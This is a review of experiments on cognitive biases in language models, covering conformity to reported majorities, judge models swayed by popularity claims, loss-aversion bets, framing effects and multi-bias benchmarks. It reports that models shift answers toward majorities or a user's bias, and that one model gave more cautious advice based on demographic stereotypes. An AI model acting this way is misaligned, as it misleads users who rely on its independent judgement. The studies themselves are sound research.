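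The experiment partly succeeds, because informational influence doesn't easily explain the differences. A performance review gives no information about which fruit would look better. It's less clear that the remaining effect is the normative influence Deutsch and Gerard described. Their participants gave up an answer they could see was right, whereas these models gave up a preference the prompt had just assigned to them, on a question with no right answer. An employee who mildly prefers apples has a sensible reason to vote for the banana if her vote will affect her review. A model that predicts her choice will also choose the banana, whether or not it has anything like a wish for approval.

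The evidence is also weaker than 120 runs per condition would normally provide. Most of the models ran at temperature 0 or 0.1, so their runs were nearly identical, and every run was about the same two fruits.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tests whether models give other people's choices more weight than they deserve as evidence. In its version of the information cascade experiment, each of nine models received one private clue and the choices of one to three advisers. The prompt stated how often the clue and the advisers were right. A weight of 1 means that the model relied on a clue or choice exactly as much as its reliability warranted.

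In a legal task where clues and advisers were right 55% of the time, the models weighted the advisers at about 1.55 and their own clue at 0.81. In a medical task with 66.7% reliability and an investment task with 70%, all the weights were below 1. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* interprets the 1.55 as a sign of something like normative influence that appears when the evidence is very uncertain.

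A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that the models may have paid too little attention to the stated percentages, which would make them overrate poor advisers and underrate good ones. The weights multiply the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 1.55 means the models treated the 55% advisers as about 58% reliable. By the same calculation, they treated the 66.7% advisers as about 61% reliable and the 70% advisers as about 65% reliable. Inattention to the percentages doesn't explain why the models trusted their own clue less than an equally reliable adviser in the legal task, but the legal setting might be responsible, since each level of reliability came with a different story. It made no difference whether the advisers were people or AI systems.

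### Frontier models and the choice of a word

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Asch's task was easy for people, so they chose one that is easy for a language model, filling in a missing word. One of their ten sentences ends with "the ______ destruction of the rainforest proceeded as scheduled". GPT-6 Luna most often filled the blank with "relentless".

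Each model first filled in each blank 100 times. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou then wrote multiple-choice questions that contrasted two words, such as the model's most frequent word and another that it had written in at least 5% of its attempts. The model answered each question 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading the answers of 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants. These participants had all chosen the word that the model chose less often when alone.

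When both possible answers were words the model often wrote, one other participant raised the share of answers matching the group by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Nearly all of this increase came with the first five participants. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The group had less influence when it chose a word that the model hadn't written in any of its 100 attempts. With ten participants, models shifted towards the group's word by an average of 30 points if it was close in meaning to their most frequent word, 24 if it was moderately close, and 0 if it was distant. No model shifted by more than 2 points towards a distant word.

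Rajasekaran and Vasileiou associate informational influence with words that a model often wrote, and normative influence with words it never wrote, though they don't claim that models feel social pressure. The normative label doesn't fit very well, because a near-synonym that never came up in 100 attempts can still look good once it's on a list. Someone who gives in to pressure will also follow the group to a clearly worse answer, as many of Asch's students did, but these models almost never did that.

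The 49-point shift is also probably not a mistake. There is no right answer to whether the destruction was "relentless" or, say, "ruthless", and other people's choices are reasonable evidence of which word sounds better. The result shows that reported majorities strongly influence frontier models, but not that the models give them too much weight.

### Judges that read what most people prefer

Tests on model judges have clearer standards because researchers start with pairs of answers, one supposedly better than the other. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave five judges four sets of such pairs and added a false statement that most people favoured the worse answer. They also gave the judges factual multiple-choice questions with a similar statement favouring a wrong option. The table shows accuracy before and after the statement was added,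 for the set of pairs with the largest drops and for mathematics questions.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Preference pairs | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 76% → 65% | 55% → 56% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | No | 75% → 19% | 43% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70% → 25% | 56% → 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Yes | 73% → 29% | 37% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 73% → 37% | 92% → 82% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not make judges more robust on the preference pairs, but their figures are slightly more favorable to reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on all four sets, and the reasoning version of Llama lost less than the original on three. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost only 4 to 11 points and did better than all the others.

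The two DeepSeek models' written reasoning followed a pattern in which they first assessed the answers independently, then noted the conflict with the majority, and gradually changed their criteria until the majority's choice came out ahead. This suggests that the majority influenced their answers, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determined its answer.

Small changes in accuracy on factual questions can accompany much larger changes in the answers themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy in chemistry fell from 53% to 43%, but it gave the same answer with and without the reported majority on only 37% of the questions. Wang and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed anyway, and they didn't measure how many.

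Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested language models as judges on 439 pairs of answers, adding to the prompt a claim that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. A judge's verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't, so they also sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed when they added the claim. They called a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for this difference was above 5 percentage points.

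None of the five language-model judges from 2026 passed this threshold. The reported majority changed about 1 extra verdict in 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 5 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 6 for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. These effects are small, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's could easily be due to chance. Three of the five judges would have counted as biased with a threshold of 2 in 100. Of the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 15 extra verdicts in 100 and GPT-4o changed 3.

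Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text. Developers offer them as cheaper judges. Five of the eight were biased, and the number of extra changes ranged from 3 to 27 in 100. Perplexity Decider and Clef made 26 and 27 extra changes, although both are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which made only 6 as an ordinary judge. All eight models changed more verdicts when the prompt claimed a majority of 90% than when it claimed 60%.

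Lukassen and colleagues can't tell whether the versions built on Qwen are so much more susceptible because of the extra training, the format of the request, or the lack of a written explanation. The ordinary judges had to explain their choice before giving a verdict, so they had a chance to consider the claim and reject it. In one sample reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the 90% and dismisses it because popularity doesn't measure accuracy.

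### Why the same model conforms in one study and resists in another

GPT-4o hardly reacted to majorities as a judge, but in an older medical experiment it followed them completely on psychiatric assessments. In *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues had it compare circles, identify brain tumours and make psychiatric assessments from children's drawings. When it answered alone, it was right every time. After five wrong answers from peers, its accuracy fell to 50% on the circles, 40% on the tumours and 0% on the drawings. When only some of the peers were wrong, its accuracy was 80% on the circles and 100% on the tumours, but still 0% on the drawings.

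Each condition had ten trials, so the difference between 50% and 40% is a single answer, but the result for the drawings is too extreme to be chance. Hadar Shoval and colleagues attribute the drawings result to the greater uncertainty of psychiatric diagnosis. However, GPT-4o answered all ten trials correctly when it worked alone, so it showed no sign of uncertainty about the drawings. The subject may still have mattered, because it's reasonable to defer more to colleagues about the meaning of a drawing than about the size of a circle.

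The contrast is just as sharp in newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 73 points towards the group's word in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, but as a judge it changed only about 5 in 100 verdicts in response to a majority. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved at least 33 points towards the group's word and changed about 6 in 100 verdicts as a judge.

One likely reason is how close the two options were. As with anchors, the same change in the odds shifts a close choice much more than a lopsided one. If a reported majority multiplies the odds of the option it supports by 9, an option the model would have chosen 40% of the time rises to 86%. An option that starts at 0.01% rises only to about 0.09%, and a researcher who asks 100 times will probably never see the model choose it.

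Rajasekaran and Vasileiou built many of their questions from words the model had used, so the options were often close. Most of the pairs the judges compared probably weren't close. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same verdict 96% of the time when Lukassen and colleagues sent a prompt again, which would be very unlikely if many of its choices had been near 50/50. If a judge has a 99% chance of choosing the better answer, multiplying the odds of the worse one by 9 only lowers that chance to 92%.

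The judge studies provide more direct support. Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests and found that typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. Verdicts changed most often when the two answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are similar models. All five of Wang's judges also lost the most accuracy on those pairs.

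Closeness is probably only part of the explanation, because the two experiments on frontier models also differ in other ways. In one, the model is given a list of the participants' answers and has to produce a word, while in the other it is given a percentage in one sentence and has to write an impartial comparison with reasons. The best evidence for closeness comes from the word experiment, where the format stayed the same and the shift fell from 49 points to 0 as the group's word became less suitable.

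In small models, the closeness of the first choice between answers explains much less. Hu and Qu found that a model's confidence in its first answer barely predicted whether it would change that answer. Even when a model had given the correct answer a probability above 0.99, six lines attributed to no speaker made it drop that answer more than half the time.

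## Bets offered to language models: loss-aversion experiments

Researchers can offer a language model the same bets they offer people and estimate its loss-aversion coefficient, λ, from the ones it accepts. They need mixed gambles, because only these combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

### From accepted bets to λ

Suppose a researcher offers a model four coin flips. Each pays $6 on heads, but the amount the model loses on tails differs from flip to flip. If value rises in a straight line with money, the model should accept a flip when $6 is more than λ times the loss.

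| Win on heads | Lose on tails | Model's choice | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $3 | Accepts | λ is at most 2 |
| $6 | $4 | Accepts | λ is at most 1.5 |
| $6 | $5 | Refuses | λ is at least 1.2 |
| $6 | $6 | Refuses | λ is at least 1 |

Together, these choices put λ between 1.2 and 1.5. To narrow the range, the researcher would have to offer bets with losses in between, such as $4.50.

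Real answers are less tidy, because a model may accept a bet in some runs and refuse it in others. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, therefore fitted a curve to how often a model accepts:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × gain − c × loss))

Here λ is c/b. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, λ is 1.2, so each extra dollar of possible loss requires an extra $1.20 of possible gain to keep the probability unchanged. The constant a represents a readiness to accept or refuse bets whatever their size.

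Bets that can only lose money can't be used to measure λ. Suppose the choice is between losing $5 for certain and a coin flip that loses $10 or nothing. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the certain loss is worth −λ × 5^0.88, or about −4.12λ, and the flip is worth −½ × λ × 10^0.88, or about −3.79λ. The flip is better whatever λ is. People who choose the flip do so because of diminishing sensitivity, which makes the second $5 of a loss hurt less than the first.

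*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that newer GPT models gambled more often when every option was a loss. GPT-4.1 did so more than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more than GPT-4. This shows a change in attitude to risk, but it isn't evidence about λ, the loss-aversion coefficient. The change isn't clearly an improvement, since a model that maximised expected value would have gambled in only 25% of those trials.

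### An early estimate

In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave lists of bets to three commercial models, ChatGPT-4-Turbo, Claude-3-Opus and Gemini-1.0-Pro. They ran each model 300 times and recorded where in each list it switched from one option to the other. They used two series of bets that offered only gains to estimate how the model valued money and probabilities. They then combined those estimates with the model's choices in a third series, which included losses, to calculate a range for the loss-aversion coefficient λ, and took the midpoint.

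Jia and colleagues concluded that the models were generally loss-averse, as people are, though to different degrees. But their method has a weakness that Zeif and Yechiam found in human studies, which is that the order and range of a list of bets affect how loss-averse people seem. The whole game also took place in one conversation, so earlier bets could influence later answers. Any error in the estimates from the gain-only bets would carry over into λ.

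### Nine models and stakes of up to £12

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg put each bet in its own prompt, which avoided the problem with lists. They ran nine post-trained models 30 times each, with 90 choices per run and stakes from 20p to £12. A third of the choices were between a mixed gamble and a guaranteed £0. The rest involved only gains or only losses.

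The table gives λ, which they estimated from the mixed gambles, and how often each model gambled across all 90 choices.

| Model | λ | Gambled when that had the higher expected value | Gambled when that had the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 83% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 97% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 94% | 10% |
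| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 99% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 97% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 84% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 32% | 23% |

The highest and lowest values of λ are the least reliable. Llama 4 Maverick refused most bets, good or bad, and none of the curves that Marks and Vollberg tried fitted its choices well. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the bets it should have refused. The other seven models have a λ between 1.03 and 1.19, so at these stakes they weighted gains and losses almost equally.

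Even the λ of 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may mean less than it seems to, because λ in this fit depends on the unit of money. The model's exponents are 0.967 for gains and 0.911 for losses, so stating the same bets in pence would multiply λ by 100^(0.967 − 0.911), or about 1.29, and the same choices would give a λ of 1.54.

Marks and Vollberg avoided this problem in a second analysis of GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 by using one exponent for both gains and losses. Kimi's λ was 1.07 when each bet came alone, 1.18 when the prompt included the model's earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the bets came in one list. GPT-5 nano's λ never exceeded 1.04 in any of these conditions. Kimi's increase resembles the finding in human studies that other bets on a list affected λ, though Kimi's list prompt also required a different form of answer.

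### How winning and losing would feel

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing each amount, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The ratings show what a model writes when it has to describe gains and losses in terms of feelings. They aren't evidence that a model feels anything, and Marks and Vollberg don't treat them as such.

When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about 50, but losses of the same size at about −26. It rated wins of £2 or less at about 38 and losses of that size at about −10. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that amount. The ratings also depended little on the amount. On the curve fitted to GPT-4o mini's answers, the rating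 for winning £12 is only about 13% higher than the rating for winning 20p.

In a similar experiment by Charpentier and colleagues in 2016, people rated gains and losses about equally. The models' ratings differed from people's in the opposite direction from loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg didn't run their own test on people, so some of the difference could come from changes to the task.

When GPT-5 nano and Kimi rated all the outcomes in one list, the gap mostly disappeared and their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. GPT-5 nano rated gains and losses equally, while Kimi now rated losses slightly more strongly. When the models rated outcomes one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, Kimi showed no clear gap, but GPT-5 nano still rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss.

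Some of this change may have little to do with how the models value money. In 25 of its 30 runs with the full list, GPT-5 nano used the amount as the rating, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. This is a reasonable way to fill in a long list, but it almost guarantees equal ratings for gains and losses of the same size.

Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that the models have one set of values for feelings, in which gains count for more, and another for choices, in which gains and losses count about equally. A choice always puts outcomes side by side, and the gap in the ratings also shrinks when outcomes are side by side. In a direct test, Marks and Vollberg found no robust evidence that the ratings helped to predict choices. The ratings seemed useful only for Kimi with its earlier answers in view, and even there, fitting an ordinary prospect-theory curve to each run separately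 worked better.

#### The stock-trading version

Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano and Kimi in a more realistic setting. In the rating task, a trading app showed that a stock had risen or fallen by some percentage, and the model rated how it would feel to discover that it owned the stock. Both models again rated gains more strongly than losses when they saw one outcome at a time. When they could also see other outcomes or earlier ratings, neither model showed a significant difference between gains and losses.

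In the choice task, the models decided whether to buy a stock before a news announcement that was equally likely to raise or lower its price. In most conditions they bought almost every time the possible rise was larger than the possible fall, and never when the two were equal. Their choices were so consistent that λ is hard to estimate precisely. The closest unequal amounts were in a ratio of 10 to 9, so any λ between 1 and about 1.1 would produce the same choices. Choices varied enough for a usable estimate only when Kimi could see its earlier ratings. That estimate was 1.007.

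### Reasoning and conversational models

Most of the models in the table made choices close to those that maximise expected value. To find out which models do this, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of bets to 20 models and 360 people. One pair was a choice between an 80% chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation. They also presented some bets as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the probabilities.

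The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Among the leading commercial models and DeepSeek's, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an agent that always maximises expected value. For conversational models, which answer without the extra training in reasoning, the correlation was below 0.5. The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models. Presenting a bet as a history of payoffs also changed the conversational models' choices much more than the reasoning models'.

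Neither group of models behaved much like people. The highest correlation with the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants' correlation with the expected-value agent was only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had deliberately chosen bets on which people tend to depart from expected value.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the difference. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaves like the conversational models, while its mathematical version behaves like the reasoning models. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation was a poor substitute for this training, and often left its choices further from expected value than asking for a one-sentence explanation did. Tak and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they turned written reasoning on and off in the same model, Qwen3. With reasoning on, the model's choices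 between a gamble and a certain gain switched sharply where the expected values were equal, but they depended much less on expected value with reasoning off.

#### What Ge's study shows about losses

When the probabilities were stated, people chose fairly consistently between possible gains but almost at random between possible losses. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The estimate for people is very uncertain, though, and the difference disappeared when they saw past payoffs instead of the probabilities.

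None of this measures loss aversion, because no bet combined a gain with a loss. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard curve, some values of λ reached the limits they had set, 0.01 and 1,000. As a proxy, they suggest comparing how consistently someone chooses between losses with how consistently they choose between gains. By that measure, their human participants would be extremely indifferent to losing money, but they may just have found the loss questions confusing.

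The study also reports that changing gains to losses affected conversational models more than people, but people have an advantage on this measure. An agent that maximises expected value should reverse its choice when gains become losses, so the measure compares how often participants pick an option among gains with how often they reject it among losses. A group that chooses at random scores as perfectly consistent, because it picks the option half the time and rejects it half the time.

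### Bets with a frightened model

Tak and colleagues used mixed gambles, coin flips in which the possible gain and loss each ranged from $5 to $14. With a neutral prompt and reasoning on, Qwen3 had a λ of about 1. They then tried to induce fear, either by prompting the model to pretend to be a frightened human or by adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

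With the frightened prompt, Qwen3 refused every bet, even a bet to win $14 or lose $5. This implies a λ of at least 14/5, or 2.8, but sets no upper limit. To draw a line on their graph, Tak and colleagues used a value 5% above the highest ratio of gain to loss that the model had refused. That value depends on the most generous bet they offered, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of λ.

Changing the activations had a more gradual effect. The model still accepted some bets, but only when the possible gain reached a minimum, however small the possible loss. Some of the change was therefore a general reluctance to bet, which the constant in the formula represents, rather than a greater weight on each dollar lost.

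Fear seems to make people more sensitive to losses too, but the model may be doing little more than following the prompt's instruction to act afraid, which wouldn't make it loss-averse. A sample of Qwen3's reasoning about a different question mentions the instruction to pretend to be afraid, then concludes that the answer should reflect it.

Tak and colleagues also looked for the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to ask more for an item than they would pay for it. With neutral prompts, all the models they tested showed the reverse. Qwen3 would sell household items for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89 for the same items. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may teach them to ask for a fair or generous price.

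### Framing is a different effect

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes the choice. Loss aversion can contribute if the new description turns a missed gain into a loss, but a framing effect can also occur without it. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested framing in five models. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option with equal expected values. In one version the options could produce gains, and in the other they could prevent losses. λ cancels out of the choice in the loss version, as it does with bets that can only lose money.

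The effect of framing choices as losses or gains varied greatly with the scenario's subject. In a military border dispute, the models chose to match the other side's move, the moderately risky option, 75% of the time when facing losses and 32% when facing gains. In a business merger, the loss and gain versions produced almost the same choices. In a career decision, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option 87% of the time when facing losses and 42% when facing gains. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form.

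Payne concludes that military scenarios produce much larger framing effects than civilian ones, but his results are more mixed. A military dispute over a trade route produced almost no effect, and the largest effect was in a sports scenario, where the models chose an all-out attack 86% of the time when facing losses and 1% when facing gains.

The sports result may not be a framing effect. The score is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The options have equal expected values in points, but a coach cares about winning the match, and losing by 17 is no worse than losing by 15. A coach who is that far behind therefore has good reason to take risks.

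### What a model can lose

A language model has no money, so it doesn't lose any when a prompt says it has lost £12. Qwen3 sometimes mentions this in its written reasoning. When Tak and colleagues asked it to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

Many human studies also use hypothetical bets, so experiments on models can still be useful without real money. But people have money and remember losing things, so they can consult their own reactions. A model might calculate expected value, predict what a person would say, or guess what the questioner wants. Its loss-aversion coefficient, λ, describes a pattern in its answers, and we can't assume that dread of losing causes that pattern.

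The pattern matters most when a model makes decisions with someone else's money. Marks and Vollberg note that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Any loss from those trades is real and falls on the customer.

A λ near 1 is good judgement for small bets if the goal is to maximise expected value. A customer who accepts every coin flip that pays £11 for a win and takes £10 for a loss will probably come out ahead after a few hundred flips. But she may hate losing enough to prefer a smaller profit with fewer losses, and an agent that ignores this doesn't serve her well. Marks and Vollberg call this an "alignment dilemma", because an agent that follows her preferences will sometimes turn down bets with a positive expected value.

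How often the dilemma arises depends on how loss-averse users are. Zeif and Yechiam found little sign of loss aversion in people at stakes like Marks and Vollberg's, so a model with a λ near 1 may be a fairly good guide to what people want from small bets. People show clearer loss aversion at around $100, which is above the stakes in Marks and Vollberg's or Tak's mixed gambles.

At higher stakes, following expected value can be bad advice even for someone who isn't loss-averse. In Ge's example, an 80% chance of $5,000 has a higher expected value than a certain $3,500, but someone with logarithmic utility and less than about $2,300 in wealth should still take the $3,500. A model needs some information about the user's finances to determine whether this applies.

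When Jia and colleagues gave Claude-3-Opus the characteristics of someone from a sexual minority or with a physical disability, the model made more cautious choices. An adviser that did the same with real clients would steer them away from good bets because of a stereotype. Asking users about their finances and their attitude to losses is safer than inferring these from their demographic characteristics.

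## Several biases measured with one test

Experiments on single biases can't show whether a model is more prone to anchoring than to loss aversion. An anchoring index of 0.3 and a λ of 1.2 are on different scales, and researchers usually measure the two in different models with different prompts. A single test of several biases gives the same models similar questions for each bias and scores all the answers the same way.

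The early studies borrowed their questions from psychology. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes a 2023 paper in which Binz and Schulz gave classic problems to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and found several human-like errors. In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. Classic problems are also so well known that a model may have read them, along with their answers, during training.

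### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188 named biases and chose 30 that come up often in research on management. They wrote a template for each bias and had GPT-4o fill in the details to create new questions. When they checked 300 of the resulting 30,000 tests by hand, they found potentially serious flaws in three.

The anchoring item first asks a manager about allocating more than 87% of a sum of money, then asks for the actual percentage. In the printed example, the money is for promoting a new service on social media.

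The bandwagon item printed in the paper applies the template to a medical case. A cardiologist's patient is stable on medication, but recent tests show a significant blockage. The prompt presents two "equally reasonable" opinions, A and B, and adds that colleagues usually express opinion A in similar cases. Opinion A is to continue the medication in the control prompt and to operate immediately in the treatment prompt. A model that chooses A both times has changed its advice to match the colleagues' opinion and counts as biased. It's hard to call this an error, since the usual view of other cardiologists is evidence about which option is better.

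The loss-aversion item offers a choice between a guaranteed gain and a coin flip that either wins more than twice the guaranteed amount or loses an amount equal to it. The options swap places between the two prompts, and a model that takes the guaranteed gain both times counts as loss-averse. Malberg and colleagues describe the flip as more profitable on average, but that is not true of every bet that fits their description. If the guaranteed gain is $100 and the flip wins $250 or loses $100, the flip is worth ½ × 250 − ½ × 100 = $75 on average, which is less than the guaranteed $100. The flip is better on average only if it can win more than three times the guaranteed amount. Some of the answers counted as loss aversion may therefore have maximised expected value.

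The table shows average scores for six of the 20 models. A score of 0 means no bias on average, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Anchoring | Bandwagon effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
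| Mean of all 20 models | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The paper's own averages are slightly lower, at 0.39, 0.33 and 0.33, apparently because they include a baseline that picks answers at random.

A model's score on one of these biases is a poor predictor of its score on another. Across the 20 models, the correlation is 0.27 between anchoring and the bandwagon effect, 0.07 between anchoring and loss aversion, and −0.16 between the bandwagon effect and loss aversion. With so few models, chance could easily produce correlations of this size. Someone choosing a model for a particular job would do better to compare scores on the bias that matters for that job than to compare overall averages.

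The models also had strongly negative average scores for status quo bias and for the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Psychologists have linked both to loss aversion in people. It's odd that the models showed loss aversion on one item but the reverse of its supposed consequences on two others. The first item may measure something else, such as a preference for guaranteed gains.

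Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested more models on fewer biases. They collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models, using 220 scenarios they developed with psychologists. The eight biases included anchoring and loss aversion but not the bandwagon effect. Average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. The researchers classified each answer by itself, so these rates don't measure shifts from a control prompt. In their example of loss aversion, the model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the 100 coins counts as biased, although someone might also take them out of an ordinary dislike of risk.

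### A score with a direction

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan took 30 of Malberg's items, five for each of six biases, and scored them with a simpler formula:

s = k × (μT − μC) / (n − 1)

The answer options are numbered. μC is the average option number the model chose over ten tries with the control prompt, and μT is the average with the treatment prompt. There are n options, so the largest possible shift is n − 1. The factor k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that s is positive when the answers move in the direction the bias would move people.

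Suppose the 11 options run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model's control answers average option 5, which is 40%. After the question about 87%, they average 6.5, or 55%. The anchor is above the control answers, so k is 1 and

s = 1 × (6.5 − 5) / 10 = 0.15

With this measure, shifts of equal size on the same scale always get equal scores. A model that moved from 80% to 90% with an anchor of 87 scores 0.1, and one that moved from 40% to 60% scores 0.2. Under Malberg's formula, the first model scored higher.

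Kraishan sent 12,350 prompts to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All seven showed anchoring in the human direction, with a mean score of +0.163, or about 16 percentage points. Loss aversion scores were negative, or opposite to the human direction, in all seven models, with a mean of −0.586, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031. Results differed greatly among the five loss aversion items, which are too few to predict results on other items. Framing, with a mean of −0.336, was the only bias with a statistically reliable reversal. Kraishan didn't test the bandwagon effect.

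A negative score for loss aversion isn't necessarily an error in the opposite direction. Because the options swap places, a model that firmly chooses the coin flip in both prompts should score −1, and one that firmly chooses the guaranteed gain should score +1. Kraishan suggests that the models may have been maximising expected value. If so, differences between the bets could explain why the items disagree, since the flip is the better choice on average only when the possible win is large enough.

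The signs of the scores are in more serious doubt. Malberg's formula usually subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas Kraishan's does the opposite. Suppose a bias raises an answer from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Malberg's formula gives a positive score only if k is −1, which makes the score −1 × (4 − 6)/6, or about +0.33. With the same k, Kraishan's formula gives −1 × (6 − 4)/6, or about −0.33.

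Kraishan took k from Malberg's benchmark. If he didn't reverse it, ordinary human-like biases would look like reversals in his results. Anchoring could be an exception because its score in the benchmark can be based on distance from the anchor, so a move up towards a high anchor is positive under both formulas. An unreversed k would therefore explain why only anchoring came out positive in every model. It would also mean that the models mostly took the guaranteed gain, as Malberg's did. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, so he may have corrected for the difference. The published formulas don't show whether he did, but the code he has released should.

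### Does longer reasoning help?

Kraishan also requested different limits on how long models could reason before answering: 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens under the three higher limits, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 under each. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 couldn't turn reasoning off and often exceeded the 1,024 limit. Because the models responded to the limits differently, Kraishan compared the scores with the number of tokens each model used.

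More reasoning did not reliably reduce the absolute size of the scores in any model. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 larger than those of the non-reasoning versions, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074.

The size of the score is a poor measure of error for the loss-aversion items. If a model works out which option has the higher expected value and firmly chooses it in both prompts, its score has the largest possible size. An improvement in its reasoning could then look like an increase in bias, whether or not the signs are right.

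The anchoring result is easier to interpret, because a model that ignored the anchor would score about 0. Longer reasoning made no reliable difference to anchoring either. But the test had only five anchoring items, and they involved decisions such as how to divide a budget, so a model had few facts to reason from.

### After a biased message from the user

People usually ask a chatbot questions in the middle of a conversation, when they may already have shown a bias of their own. Weerasekara and colleagues tested whether this changes the model's answers, using Malberg's items for nine biases, including the three discussed here. Eight models answered each item with no earlier message, after a neutral message from the user, and after a user message that showed one of the nine biases. For example, a user showing the bandwagon effect might mention that every other department has already signed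 up. The 24,300 biased messages covered every pairing of a bias shown by the user with a bias tested in the model.

The table gives the average size of the bias score for four of the models.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

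Scores were higher after a biased message than after no message in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051. But a neutral message also raised scores in seven models, and in six of those it raised them more than a biased message did. Most of the increase therefore came from having an earlier exchange, and the user's bias often reduced it. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models learn in post-training to resist obvious bias in a user's message.

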